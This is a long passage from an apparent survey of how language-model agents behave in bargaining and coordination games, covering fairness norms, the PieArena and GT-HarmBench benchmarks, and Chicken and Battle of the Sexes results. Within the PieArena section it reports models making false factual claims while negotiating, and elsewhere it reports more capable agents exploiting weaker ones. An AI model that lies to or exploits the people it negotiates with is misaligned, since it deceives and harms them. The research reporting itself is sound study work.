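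When the emotion was in the prompt, the models often reasoned about which choice should follow from it instead of writing in an emotional tone. Tak and colleagues suggest that the ultimatum results were so consistent because the game and its emotional effects are well represented in training data. An agent told to feel sad may refuse $2 because it has learned that sad people refuse low offers. Changing the activations avoids an explicit instruction, but the link between sadness and refusal could still come from the training data.

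Sadness also made the reasoning models give more in a dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, so fear of refusal cannot explain the effect. Human experiments have found the same effect, and the models could have learned it from descriptions of those experiments too.

### When delay shrinks the sum

Most real negotiators can answer a poor offer with one of their own. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) includes a bargaining game that allows this. Alice proposes a division, and if Bob refuses, he proposes the next one. They alternate until one accepts, and both get zero if the game ends without a deal. As in Liang and Xu's negotiations, a discount factor reduces the value of a deal with each round of delay. Alice's factor is δ_A and Bob's is δ_B.

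The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 what purely self-interested players would do if the game had no final round and both knew both discount factors. They agree immediately, and Alice's share is

*p*\* = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B).

If the sum is 100 and both discount factors are 0.9, Alice keeps 0.1/0.19, or 52.6, and offers Bob 47.4. If Bob refused, he would propose next and get 52.6 in that round, but that is worth only 0.9 × 52.6 = 47.4 to him now, so he has no reason to wait.

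Suppose that Bob's factor is 0.8 and Alice's is still 0.9. Alice keeps 0.2/0.28 of the sum, or 71.4, and offers Bob 28.6. Bob would get 35.7 as the next proposer, which is worth 0.8 × 35.7 = 28.6 to him now. His greater impatience has cut the lowest offer he should accept from 47.4 to 28.6, although nobody's idea of fairness has changed.

Selfish players also split the sum almost equally when they are patient and have equal discount factors. With both factors at 0.95, Alice gets 51.3 and Bob 48.7. A near-equal split in this game is therefore weak evidence of a fairness norm unless one player is noticeably more patient than the other.

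Shapira and colleagues score the fairness of a deal as 1 − 4(*p* − ½)², where *p* is Alice's share before discounting. An equal split scores 1, the 71.4 to 28.6 split scores 0.82, and giving everything to one player scores 0. They measure efficiency by adding the two discounted shares, so a deal in round *t* scores

δ_A^(*t* − 1) *p* + δ_B^(*t* − 1) (1 − *p*).

An immediate deal scores 1 for efficiency however the players divide the money. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 per round, an equal split in round three scores 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.725. Failed talks score 0 for efficiency but 1 for fairness, because both sides get the same amount. The fairness score therefore means little without the efficiency score.

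Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 played about 33,700 of these bargaining games against each other or copies of themselves. Shapira and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the rules affected the scores. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to games in which the agents knew each other's discount factors, could not send messages and did not know when the game would end.

| Discount factors and messages | Efficiency, end unknown | Fairness, end unknown | Efficiency, 12 rounds | Fairness, 12 rounds |
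|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, with messages | +2.8 | +4.4 | −0.2 | +4.4 |
| Private, no messages | +2.2 | +2.8 | −0.8 | +3.0 |
| Known, with messages | +1.6 | +0.9 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Known, no messages | 0 | 0 | −3.7 | −0.8 |

Agents divided the money somewhat more equally when they could not see each other's discount factors. This may be because an agent that knows the other side is impatient can exploit that, while an agent without that information may propose half. More failed talks could also have raised the fairness score, but this is unlikely because efficiency rose too. The effect is only three to four points, so other factors mostly determined the splits. Still, the splits would not have changed at all if the agents had a fixed attachment to equal shares.

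### What people consider appropriate

An agent that negotiates for someone also faces other people's expectations. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate various choices were when made by a person or by a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one, so the experiments measured what people thought others would consider appropriate. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1.

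The British participants rated all eleven whole-pound splits of £10 in a dictator game. The equal split had the highest average rating whether a person or a model made the decision, but participants rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model chose them. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4 (0.21) or £5 (0.20). Nearly twice as many participants considered giving away the whole £10 the most appropriate choice when a model was dividing the money as when a person was.

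The American participants rated a refusal in an ultimatum game about the same whether it came from a person or from a model acting for someone. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to object to machines enforcing fairness in this way, but found no significant difference.

The participants found it more appropriate to refuse an offer when it came from a model, but the difference was significant only when the model offered the responder more than half. They found refusing a low offer about equally appropriate whoever made it. Perhaps people already consider such refusals acceptable, so the proposer's identity makes little difference, but the experiment does not test this.

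These are judgements, and people may act differently when their own money is at stake. Niszczota and Antoniou cite earlier experiments in which players demanded more before accepting an offer from a language model, which suggests the norms do affect behaviour. An agent that proposes an equal split may therefore face more resistance than a person making the same offer.

### Preference, imitation or prediction

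An agent that insists on equal splits may have something like a preference for fairness. It may also be repeating what it learned in training about a famous game, or predicting what a person would do. The experiments best support the last two explanations, especially when the agent refuses an offer.

GPT-4 behaved very differently depending on the character it was playing. It accepted virtually every positive offer in the standard game run by Bianchi and colleagues. When Coletta and colleagues had it play a character called Jerry, it refused either very low offers or unequal ones, depending on how Jerry was described. The experiments differed in other ways, but if GPT-4 had a strong preference of its own, it should have appeared in both. A model that predicts how the described character would act could produce all these results.

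Familiarity with the game could also lead a model to either answer. Economics texts explain both that a player who wants only money should accept any positive offer and that real people often refuse low ones. A model that recognises the game can repeat either point, depending on the prompt. GPT-4's answers changed when Bianchi and colleagues added a turn, which fits this explanation.

The best evidence that models prefer equal shares comes from games like the dictator game, in which the other player cannot reject the split. Ferraz and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 was more altruistic than people in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. But the dictator game is also famous, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. In the Heidelberg experiment, any preference the models had for equal shares was easy to override, since a few sentences about personality reduced equal offers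 from 91% to 17%.

Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by asking an agent, before it makes an offer, how likely the other side is to accept a low one. In the €40 game, an agent that expects an €8 offer to be accepted 80% of the time but still offers half gives up about €6 on average, so fear of rejection does not explain the offer. Researchers could also present the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story, without naming the game or assigning a personality. If the agent still offers half, it is less likely to be reciting a known result.

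A model's preference for equal shares is harder to separate from its prediction of what the characters would do, because a model trained to behave like a fair person may be doing both. Changing irrelevant details about the characters would help, since a preference for equal shares should stay the same while a prediction can shift, as text-davinci-002's did when the titles changed.

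## What agents treat as fair when the parties value things differently

When two parties divide a sum of money, a dollar counts the same for both, so an equal split is the obvious candidate for a fair one. When they value the same thing differently, several splits could be considered fair. Each party can then ask for no more than it thinks fair, and their demands can still add up to more than there is to divide.

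### Competing definitions of a fair split

Suppose Alice and Bob must divide 100 units of a resource. Each unit is worth 1 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob, and both get zero if they fail to agree. If Alice takes *x* units, her payoff is *x* and Bob's is 0.5(100 − *x*). They could choose *x* by any of these rules:

- Equal shares: each takes 50 units. Alice's payoff is 50 and Bob's is 25.
- Equal payoffs: *x* = 0.5(100 − *x*), so Alice takes 33.3 units and Bob 66.7. Each has a payoff of 33.3.
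- Greatest total payoff: the payoffs add up to 50 + 0.5*x*, so Alice takes everything. Bob gets nothing and has no reason to agree.
- The Nash bargaining solution: they maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement outcome. Here that is *x* × 0.5(100 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 50.
- Envy-freeness: neither would rather have the other's portion. Alice and Bob each need at least 50 units for that, so 50 each is the only envy-free way to divide all 100.

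*Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) describes each such solution as maximising a different measure of joint payoff: the sum, the product or the smaller of the two payoffs. In this example, maximising the smaller payoff makes the two payoffs equal.

If Alice insists on equal shares and Bob on equal payoffs, she demands 50 units and he demands 66.7. Their demands total 116.7 units, but only 100 are available, so both get zero. Both would have done better under either proposal, since Bob's payoff would have been 25 under hers and Alice's 33.3 under his. Each agent applied its rule correctly, so checking their reasoning would not help them.

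Bob can argue that under equal shares, Alice benefits twice as much as he does. Alice can reply that his rule rewards him for caring less about the resource. The rule also gives him a reason to lie if his valuation is private. If he claims that a unit is worth only 0.25 to him, equal payoffs require *x* = 0.25(100 − *x*), and his share rises from 66.7 units to 80. The same lie would not change the Nash solution, because halving Bob's payoffs halves the product of the two payoffs at every split, so the product is still highest when each gets 50 units.

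Agents also disagree about whether their payoffs are comparable. Two firms can compare profits in dollars, but when an experimenter writes a separate points table for each agent, 30 points for one may not equal 30 points for the other. Equalizing payoffs and maximizing their total both require such comparisons, while the Nash solution and envy-freeness do not.

### When one party has an alternative

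Now suppose that a unit is worth 1 to both, but Alice can get 40 on her own if the talks fail, while Bob can get nothing. A deal adds only 60 to the 40 they would have anyway. If they split that gain equally, each gets 30 of it, so Alice ends up with 70 and Bob with 30. Splitting the units equally would give them 50 each. If Alice holds out for 70 and Bob for 50, their demands total 120 units and the talks fail again.

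Bob may think it unfair for Alice to get a larger share because she has an alternative, while Alice may think it unfair to ignore the alternative, since 40 of the units were hers to begin with. Payment rules in experiments often settle this question in advance. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), players trade chips that they value differently, and each earns the increase in the value of its holdings. Two players could therefore earn equal amounts and finish with holdings of very different value.

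The disagreement becomes sharper when both differences apply at once. This table gives the number of units that Alice receives under each rule:

| Rule | A unit is worth 0.5 to Bob | Alice can get 40 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal payoffs | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Equal gains over no deal | 33.3 | 70 | 60 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Greatest total payoff | 100 | Any split | 100 |

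In the last column, equal payoffs would give Alice less than the 40 she can get alone, so she should refuse. An agent that applied the equal-payoff rule without considering outside options would propose this deal anyway and might then blame Alice for being stubborn.

### Dividing different items

With several kinds of items, equal shares may not be possible. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) includes a prompt in which a model acts as a broker between Alice and Bob, who are dividing three books, a hat and two balls. Each book is worth 1 to Alice and nothing to Bob, the hat is worth 3 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and each ball is worth 2 to Alice and 4 to Bob. The model's task is to propose a deal that gives them equal or similar payoffs.

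No division gives them equal payoffs. One of the closest gives Alice the books and a ball, worth 5 to her, and Bob the hat and the other ball, worth 6 to him. If Alice instead takes the books and the hat while Bob takes both balls, she gets 6 and he gets 8. The second division is less equal, but both are better off. An agent that cared only about keeping the gap small would reject it in favor of the first, while one that wanted to raise the lower payoff would accept it.

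The 6 and 8 split also has the greatest total and the greatest product. It is envy-free too, because Alice values Bob's balls at 4 and Bob values Alice's items at 2. Two agents who settle on it might be following any of these rules, or they might be purely selfish and have stopped when neither could get more.

Some experimenters impose a fairness rule in advance. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) counts an allocation as an agreement only if it is envy-free. In each round, an agent uses its current estimate of the other's valuations to look for the allocation that would benefit it most without making the other envious. The other agent can refuse if the allocation isn't envy-free or if another envy-free allocation would suit it better. Envy-free results are therefore evidence that the agents can follow this procedure, but little evidence of what the models would consider fair without it.

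### Fairness when strategies compete

A fair-minded strategy may work well with a similar partner and badly with an aggressive one. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) tested this by having agents divide items that each side valued differently. They compared nine versions of language models with simple scripted strategies and agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn more reward.

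Smithline and colleagues analyzed a larger game in which each player's only decision is which agent to send. The payoffs are the average results of matches between the agents. An equilibrium of this game is a mixture of agents for each player, such that no player would gain by switching.

For example, suppose players choose between two agents, one tough and one accommodating. Two accommodating agents get 50 each, a tough agent gets 70 against an accommodating one, which gets 30, and two tough agents get nothing. If 40% of players choose the tough agent, it earns 0.6 × 70 = 42 on average. The accommodating agent earns 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50, which is also 42, so nobody gains by switching. Two tough agents meet in 16% of matches and always fail to agree. A third agent that earned 36 against this mixture would have a regret of 6, the amount its user loses by choosing it.

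Smithline and colleagues measured regret, total payoff and envy-freeness for such equilibria, and resampled their data to estimate uncertainty. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total payoff and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit, so individual success went together with good results for the pair.

This makes sense when the parties value items differently, because an agent can then raise both sides' payoffs by finding the kind of exchange that Davidson and colleagues' GPT-4 agents usually missed. Smithline and colleagues also found that gradually adding strategic guidance to the prompt reduced blatant mistakes, so at least some of the poor results came from weak play rather than a different idea of fairness.

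In 2026, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reported on more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models allocated items, bargained over treaties or divided a public budget. More capable agents raised the joint result but also took more from weaker agents, and the change from fair to exploitative play occurred among current frontier models. For example, a stronger agent might raise the total from 80 to 100 but leave its partner with 30 instead of 40. Capability gaps had less effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Giving agents more time to reason did not reliably improve their results.

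A scripted strategy called "Tough", which rigidly held its position, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models that Smithline and colleagues tested. An agent can do badly against such a partner by giving too much away or by refusing until the talks fail. An envy-freeness score cannot distinguish between these cases unless it excludes failed talks. When both agents end up with nothing, neither has reason to envy the other. The scale that Shapira and colleagues use likewise counts a failed negotiation as perfectly fair.

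### Business-school cases in PieArena

*PieArena* takes its cases from a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In two cases, the parties negotiate only a price, in one for a small property and in the other for clearing storm debris. Two others are negotiations over job offers, with six or seven issues such as salary, start date and location. In the remaining scored case, an inventor licenses a health product to a company for an upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve it.

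The inventor and the company value the bonus differently because they disagree about the chance of approval. Suppose the inventor estimates it at 60% and the company at 20%. Replacing 4 million of the upfront payment with a bonus of 10 million saves the company 2 million by its own estimate (4 − 0.2 × 10) and gains the inventor 2 million by hers (0.6 × 10 − 4). Both expect to profit, although they cannot both be right about the odds.

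The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds and must then submit identical terms. A program calculates each side's gain, which is its payoff minus what it would have got by walking away. A side's score is its percentage of the two sides' combined gain, called the "pie".

Half the pie therefore means half the gain from agreement. When Alice can get 40 alone, a 70-30 split gives each side 50% of the pie. If they take 50 units each, Alice gains 10 of the 60 units in the pie, or 17%, and Bob gains 50, or 83%. An agent that always insisted on equal shares of the total would look weak when playing Alice and ruthless when playing Bob. The negotiation scholar Barry Nalebuff, whose work *PieArena* cites, recommends dividing the pie evenly, but *PieArena* ranks models higher the more of the pie they take.

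#### Results against students

The human comparison draws on 167 sessions. In 23 of these, two students negotiated the six-issue job offer with each other and on average achieved 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain. GPT-5 achieved 96.0% in self-play, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.4%).

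Each model also played in a "pro" mode, where it kept private notes on both sides' offers and priorities and wrote a plan before each message. In this mode, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students. But these averages leave out talks without a verified agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 75.4% to 86.0% in pro mode, while its verified agreements fell from 20 out of 20 to 12 out of 20. If failed talks count as zero, its average instead falls from 75.4% to 51.6%.

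In the property sale, students always played the seller and GPT-5 the buyer, and neither side knew the other's limit. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie across a balanced set of 68 completed deals. In the seven-issue job offer, students had just had coaching on this type of case and GPT-5 used pro mode. The students took 53.8% across 40 deals, which was not statistically different from an even split.

Only 19 of the 68 students in the property analysis and nine of the 40 in the job analysis listed an MBA as their programme, although *PieArena* claims "MBA-level" performance in its title. Most of the rest came from other business programmes.

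Many deals between students and GPT-5 must have given one side much more of the gain, with the differences nearly cancelling out in the average of 53.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, which with 40 deals implies a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Students also earned more points as recruiters than as candidates (33,675 compared with 23,100), though this gap could be due to chance.

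#### Differences between models

The 13 models also played against one another. The first two columns below show each model's average percentage of the pie when it negotiated only a price (for clearing debris) and when it negotiated several terms. The third column shows how often the model correctly calculated its own payoff from the final contract.

| Model | Price only | Several terms | Own payoff correct |
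|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 55.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 56.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.0% | 46.2% | 5.4% |
| o4-mini-high | 51.3% | 36.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.7% | 58.9% | 83.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 36.0% | 42.4% | 44.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 took less than half of the gain in one type of case and well over half in the other, and o4-mini-high did the opposite. Neither model seems to aim for a fixed percentage. GPT-4.1 could hardly have aimed for one, because it almost never identified what a contract was worth to it.

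Agents that need to learn each other's valuations also have to cope with dishonesty. A judging model counted about 40 false factual claims per 100 messages from Gemini 3 Pro, 23 from GPT-5 and six from Grok 3 Mini. In the cases with several terms, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a surprisingly small gain of about 3 percentage points of the pie.

Verified agreement rates ranged from 79% to 96%, but the choice of models probably raised them. *PieArena* excluded any model that failed to reach a deal with itself even once in six attempts at the six-issue job offer, and later added some newly released models. Because this screening removed the models most likely to miss a deal, the benchmark is better suited to ranking negotiators than to estimating how often a typical model deadlocks.

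### Telling the norms apart

Neither study identifies the norm an agent follows. Smithline and colleagues measure whether the final allocation is envy-free, and *PieArena* measures how the parties divide the gain. Different rules can lead to the same result, and results can vary widely under a single rule.

The bicycle sale, with its limits of 60 and 80, illustrates the second problem. If the seller opens at 90, the buyer opens at 64 and they sincerely split the difference, the price is 77. The seller gets 17 of the 20 available, or 85%. This score makes the seller look greedy, although both sides used a rule that many people consider fair.

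An earlier experiment also shows that a final split can depart from a trained agent's aim. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) selected agents that, when playing other agents, had earned the most for themselves, achieved the highest combined score or produced the least inequality. These agents then divided items with 129 people over 547 games. Even with the agent selected for low inequality, the two sides averaged 7.39 and 5.98 points.

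A better test would use cases where the rules predict different splits. If a unit is worth 0.5 to Bob and Alice can get 40 alone, four of the rules give different results. Alice gets 33.3 units under equal payoffs, 50 under equal shares, 60 under equal gains and 70 under the Nash solution. Both agents should know all the valuations and outside options, so that a wrong guess about them is not mistaken for a fairness principle. The experimenters could then change one number at a time. If Bob's valuation falls and an agent's proposal stays the same, the agent is not equalising payoffs. If Alice's outside option improves and the proposal stays the same, the agent is not following the Nash solution. Envy-freeness needs a separate case with different items, because it predicts the same split as equal shares when the parties divide a single resource.

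The model should first divide the units between Alice and Bob as a neutral judge, with no stake of its own and no risk that either refuses. It should then play Alice and, in separate runs, Bob. A model that recommends 60 units for Alice as a judge, demands 70 when playing Alice and offers her only 50 when playing Bob is choosing whichever norm favours its own side. Two copies of such a model would clash despite having the same training.

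Some failures would still come from poor arithmetic. To control for this, experimenters could tell the model which rule to use, as with the broker that was told to find similar payoffs, and check that it calculates the right numbers. They could then pair the model with scripted partners that each follow a known rule, and record which splits it refuses and how much it gives up by refusing them.

To test whether clashing norms cause deadlock, experimenters would pair models that follow the same fairness rule, then pair models that follow different ones. If the mixed pairs deadlocked more often at similar levels of skill, incompatible norms would be the likely cause. Experimenters could also explain to some of the mixed pairs what both rules are and why their demands conflict. Pairs that still deadlocked would understand the disagreement but be unwilling to give way.

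## Who gives way when both sides prefer different agreements

Two agents can understand why they disagree and still fail to reach a deal because neither gives way. Researchers can test this by removing the dialogue and letting each player only hold firm or yield. The standard games for this are Battle of the Sexes and Chicken, which both work like the Nash demand game with only two possible demands.

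### Two games in which firmness can pay

In the game Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but they disagree about which one. The name comes from an example about a couple choosing between football and ballet. Suppose Alice's and Bob's companies must each choose a charging plug, A or B, without knowing the other's choice. Both companies sell more if the plugs match, but Alice's already makes A and Bob's already makes B, so each would rather match on its own plug.

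| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | Alice 10, Bob 7 | Both 0 |
| Alice chooses B | Both 0 | Alice 7, Bob 10 |

If Alice thinks Bob will choose A with probability *p*, choosing A earns her 10*p* on average and choosing B earns her 7(1 − *p*). Holding firm by choosing A is better whenever *p* is above 7/17, or about 41%, so she should do it even if she thinks Bob is slightly more likely to hold firm than to yield. But if Bob reasons the same way about her, they both hold firm and get nothing. They also get nothing if both yield, because each chooses the other's preferred plug, so the plugs don't match.

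The game has three equilibria. In two of them, both players choose the same plug. In the third, each player chooses at random, holding firm 59% of the time. They then match in 48% of games and average 4.1 points each, less than the 7 that either would get by giving way to a firm partner.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses a little. If neither swerves, both lose heavily.

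| | Bob yields | Bob holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice yields | Both 0 | Alice −1, Bob 1 |
| Alice holds firm | Alice 1, Bob −1 | Both −10 |

With these payoffs, Alice should hold firm only if she is more than 90% sure that Bob will yield. At 95%, she gains an average of 0.45 by holding firm and loses an average of 0.05 by yielding. If Bob is equally sure that Alice will yield, they crash and each loses 10. A player gains by convincing the other that it won't yield, so threats and commitments are tempting.

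### GPT-4 and taking turns

Players who meet repeatedly can solve Battle of the Sexes by taking turns, and people often settle on this pattern. In the plug example, each player would average 8.5 points per round.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do the same. The models played ten rounds of each game against one another and against simple scripts. The prompt gave the payoffs, labelled the options F and J, and listed all earlier moves. The models answered with a single token, so they could not reason in writing.

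One script alternated between the two options, starting with the one its opponent preferred. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite instead of adapting. With the plug payoffs, following the script's pattern for ten rounds would earn 85 points, compared with 50 for always choosing the favourite. GPT-4's stubbornness therefore lowered its own score as well as its partner's. The result held when Akata and colleagues changed the options' order and labels and the units of payment. When they changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 did better with the other option, it switched to that option and stuck to it.

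GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When asked, it correctly predicted its partner's next move from round five onwards, and from round three when it was shown the game as an outside observer. Akata and colleagues then made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and it began alternating in round six. With the plug payoffs, it would earn 71 points if it held firm for five rounds and then matched every move. With Andric's ledger, agents also acted differently once they had to write down what the others were doing.

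The journal version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), predicting first significantly improved coordination and made human participants more likely to think they were playing with a person.

GPT-4 was also unforgiving when Akata and colleagues had it play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round three.

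### Newer models in repeated games

These results come from models from 2023 and earlier, and later models vary widely. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), GPT-4o usually failed to match in the first round of Battle of the Sexes but reached moderate coordination by the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished close to perfect coordination, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. One player could have given way every time, so a high rate of matching does not show that the players took turns.

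The closest follow-up is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which Affonso (2026) reused Akata and colleagues' prompt structure with 25 newer models. The opponents in Battle of the Sexes again included a script that alternated. But Affonso reports only one coordination rate per model, averaged over six games. These averages ranged from 62% to 85%. A model that never took turns could still average 70%, for example, if it coordinated half the time in three of the games and 90% of the time in the other three. The nine frontier models also played each script only once per game. The study therefore does not show whether newer models have overcome GPT-4's difficulty with taking turns.

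Affonso's results on forgiveness are also hard to compare with GPT-4's. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 4.5% of the rounds that followed an opponent's defection, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 0.4%. Affonso calls Gemini 3.1 Pro a "grudge-holder", but a player that copies its opponent's last move would score zero on this measure, even though it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again.

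The evidence on Chicken is clearer and suggests that newer models usually yield. Twenty of Affonso's 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of how often they took the risky option. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models mostly started out yielding 90% of the time. When told how similar the other player was to them, they yielded more often, usually every time, whatever the similarity score. If both players yield, they avoid the crash in Chicken but get nothing in Battle of the Sexes.

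### GT-HarmBench

Abstract games with point scores may say little about how a model would advise a government or a hospital. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, put the same choices into realistic stories. They started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out the 604 that involved a strategic choice between several parties and matched them to six simple games. It then wrote a scenario for each match, told from both sides, with hidden payoffs for every outcome. After GPT-5.1 had also filtered out weak scenarios, 1,535 remained. (An earlier version of the benchmark had 2,009 scenarios and an overall result of 62%.)

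Each of 15 models, the newest from late 2025, read both sides of a scenario separately and recommended an action for each. Cobben and colleagues counted the outcome of the two actions as a success if it gave the two sides the greatest total payoff. The models succeeded in 61% of cases.

| Game | Difficulty | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Both lose heavily if neither yields | 379 | 77% |
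| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different matches | 141 | 47% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both lose if both do | 490 | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | The best outcome requires both to take a risk | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must match, and either match is equally good | 180 | 80% |
| No Conflict | One outcome is best for both | 28 | 100% |

The 47% success rate in Battle of the Sexes is below the 50% that two players would achieve by choosing at random. GPT-5 Nano matched in only 23% of scenarios. If each copy held firm independently at the same rate, either holding firm or yielding 87% of the time would produce that result, so the success rate alone does not show whether GPT-5 Nano was stubborn or too accommodating.

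Two such copies can match at most half the time unless something in the scenario points both towards the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 matched in 68% of scenarios, so it must have picked up on such cues. The cues might have been sensible, such as one option being safer, or superficial. In a version of the Coordination scenarios that showed the payoffs, shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that models partly relied on choosing the first option.

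Most models did far better in Chicken than in Battle of the Sexes. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 91% of Chicken scenarios but only 40% of Battle of the Sexes scenarios, and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 87% and 50%. Qwen3 8B was an exception, with 36% and 40%. Some of the gap between the two games could come from a general readiness to give way, because a model that always yields avoids every crash in Chicken but never matches a copy of itself in Battle of the Sexes.

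The 77% in Chicken depends heavily on the payoffs that GPT-5.1 made up. In the driving example, the total payoff is zero whether both drivers yield or only one does, so both outcomes count as successes. If the driver who holds firm gained 2 instead of 1, the total would be higher when only one yields, and both yielding would count as a failure. About a third of the Chicken scenarios have an exact tie between these two outcomes.

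Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs 1,000 times while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes the same. The models' overall scores fell by an average of 8 points, entirely because of Chicken. Since Chicken makes up a quarter of the scenarios, the success rate there must have fallen by about 32 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed. How often both sides hold firm is a better measure of dangerous stubbornness, because the resulting crash is the worst outcome whatever the exact payoffs.

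### Payoffs, messages and mediators

Cobben and colleagues also found that adding numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories made the models more self-interested. The share of outcomes with the greatest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, while the share that were Nash equilibria rose by 7.7 points. The first share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o. When the Prisoner's Dilemma prompts contained only payoffs and no story, about 91% of outcomes were mutual defection, the game's Nash equilibrium. A model that looks selfish in an abstract game may therefore give more cooperative advice when the prompt describes the people affected.

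In another experiment, six of the models read the scenarios with an added paragraph describing one of five arrangements between the two sides: an exchange of messages, a binding contract, a contract with penalties, side payments, or a trusted mediator. All five raised the average success rate across the six games from a baseline of 62%. The mediator raised it the most, by 31 points, and the binding contract the least, by 3 points.

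In Chicken, however, messages and plain contracts made things worse. Models that were told the other side would swerve often went straight, which is the best reply to someone who is sure to yield. Both sides reasoned this way, and the crash rate rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. A reassurance that one side will back down can thus cause a crash instead of preventing one, unless it also gives the other side a reason to back down.

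A mediator can avoid this problem by giving each player a private recommendation. In the plug example, the mediator could toss a coin to pick a plug and recommend it to both companies. If the mediator recommends B and Alice expects Bob to comply, she can expect 7 points from choosing B and none from choosing A. If both comply, each company averages 8.5 points. The 31-point gain may overstate how well models understand this logic, since a model can follow a recommendation just because it is in the prompt.

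### What a single choice leaves out

In a price negotiation, an agent that keeps repeating the same demand could be bluffing, waiting for a better offer, or unsure of the other side's limit. In the payoff-table versions of Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, both players know what every outcome is worth and their choices are final. Neither player can be talked into a bad deal or lose track of an agreement. It is therefore much easier to see whether an agent will risk the worst outcome for a chance of the best one.

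Interpreting the choice still requires knowing what the agent expects the other side to do. If an agent in the driving example expects the other driver to yield, holding firm is a reasonable gamble. If it expects the other driver to go straight and holds firm anyway, it gives up 9 points to avoid backing down. Researchers could separate these cases by asking for a prediction along with each choice, as Akata and colleagues did for GPT-4. In GT-HarmBench, the model only advises one side, so it is also unclear whether it would act the same way itself.

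These games also exclude most of what negotiators do to avoid a clash. Alice could offer Bob 1.5 points to accept plug A, leaving each with 8.5. She could propose using A this year and B next year, or explain that she can't switch her factory until the spring. An agent that would accept any of these compromises can look stubborn when its only options are A and B. An agent that yields in Chicken could make large demands when it can choose from a range of splits.

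Letting agents exchange messages does not always help them coordinate when their options stay the same. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents playing Battle of the Sexes in English and Arabic often coordinated slightly better without messages, especially in one-shot games, though there were few runs. In contrast, Yao and colleagues' agents wasted far fewer rounds when they could talk about how to share a stock of resources. They had many possible divisions to discuss, whereas in each round of Battle of the Sexes one side must accept its second choice for the two to agree.

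## How agents respond to threats and binding commitments

A party to a real dispute can usually threaten to hurt the other side unless it gets its way, which a driver in Chicken cannot do. The outcome depends on whether the other side believes the threat and whether either side has already bound itself to a response.

### Threats, warnings and commitments

A speaker makes a threat when it says it will harm the other party unless that party complies, and it would otherwise have no reason to cause that harm. A warning describes what the speaker would do anyway for its own benefit. "Pay 67 or I'll sell to my neighbour for 66" is a warning from the bicycle seller, because selling to the neighbour is the seller's next best option. "Pay 79 or I'll smash the bicycle" is a threat, because the seller would lose the bicycle too. A commitment binds the party that makes it, and can back up a threat,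 a promise or a refusal to give in.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a case where Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose that leaving would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and that the ads would cost him $400.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
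|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens and Bob gives in | +200 | −200 |
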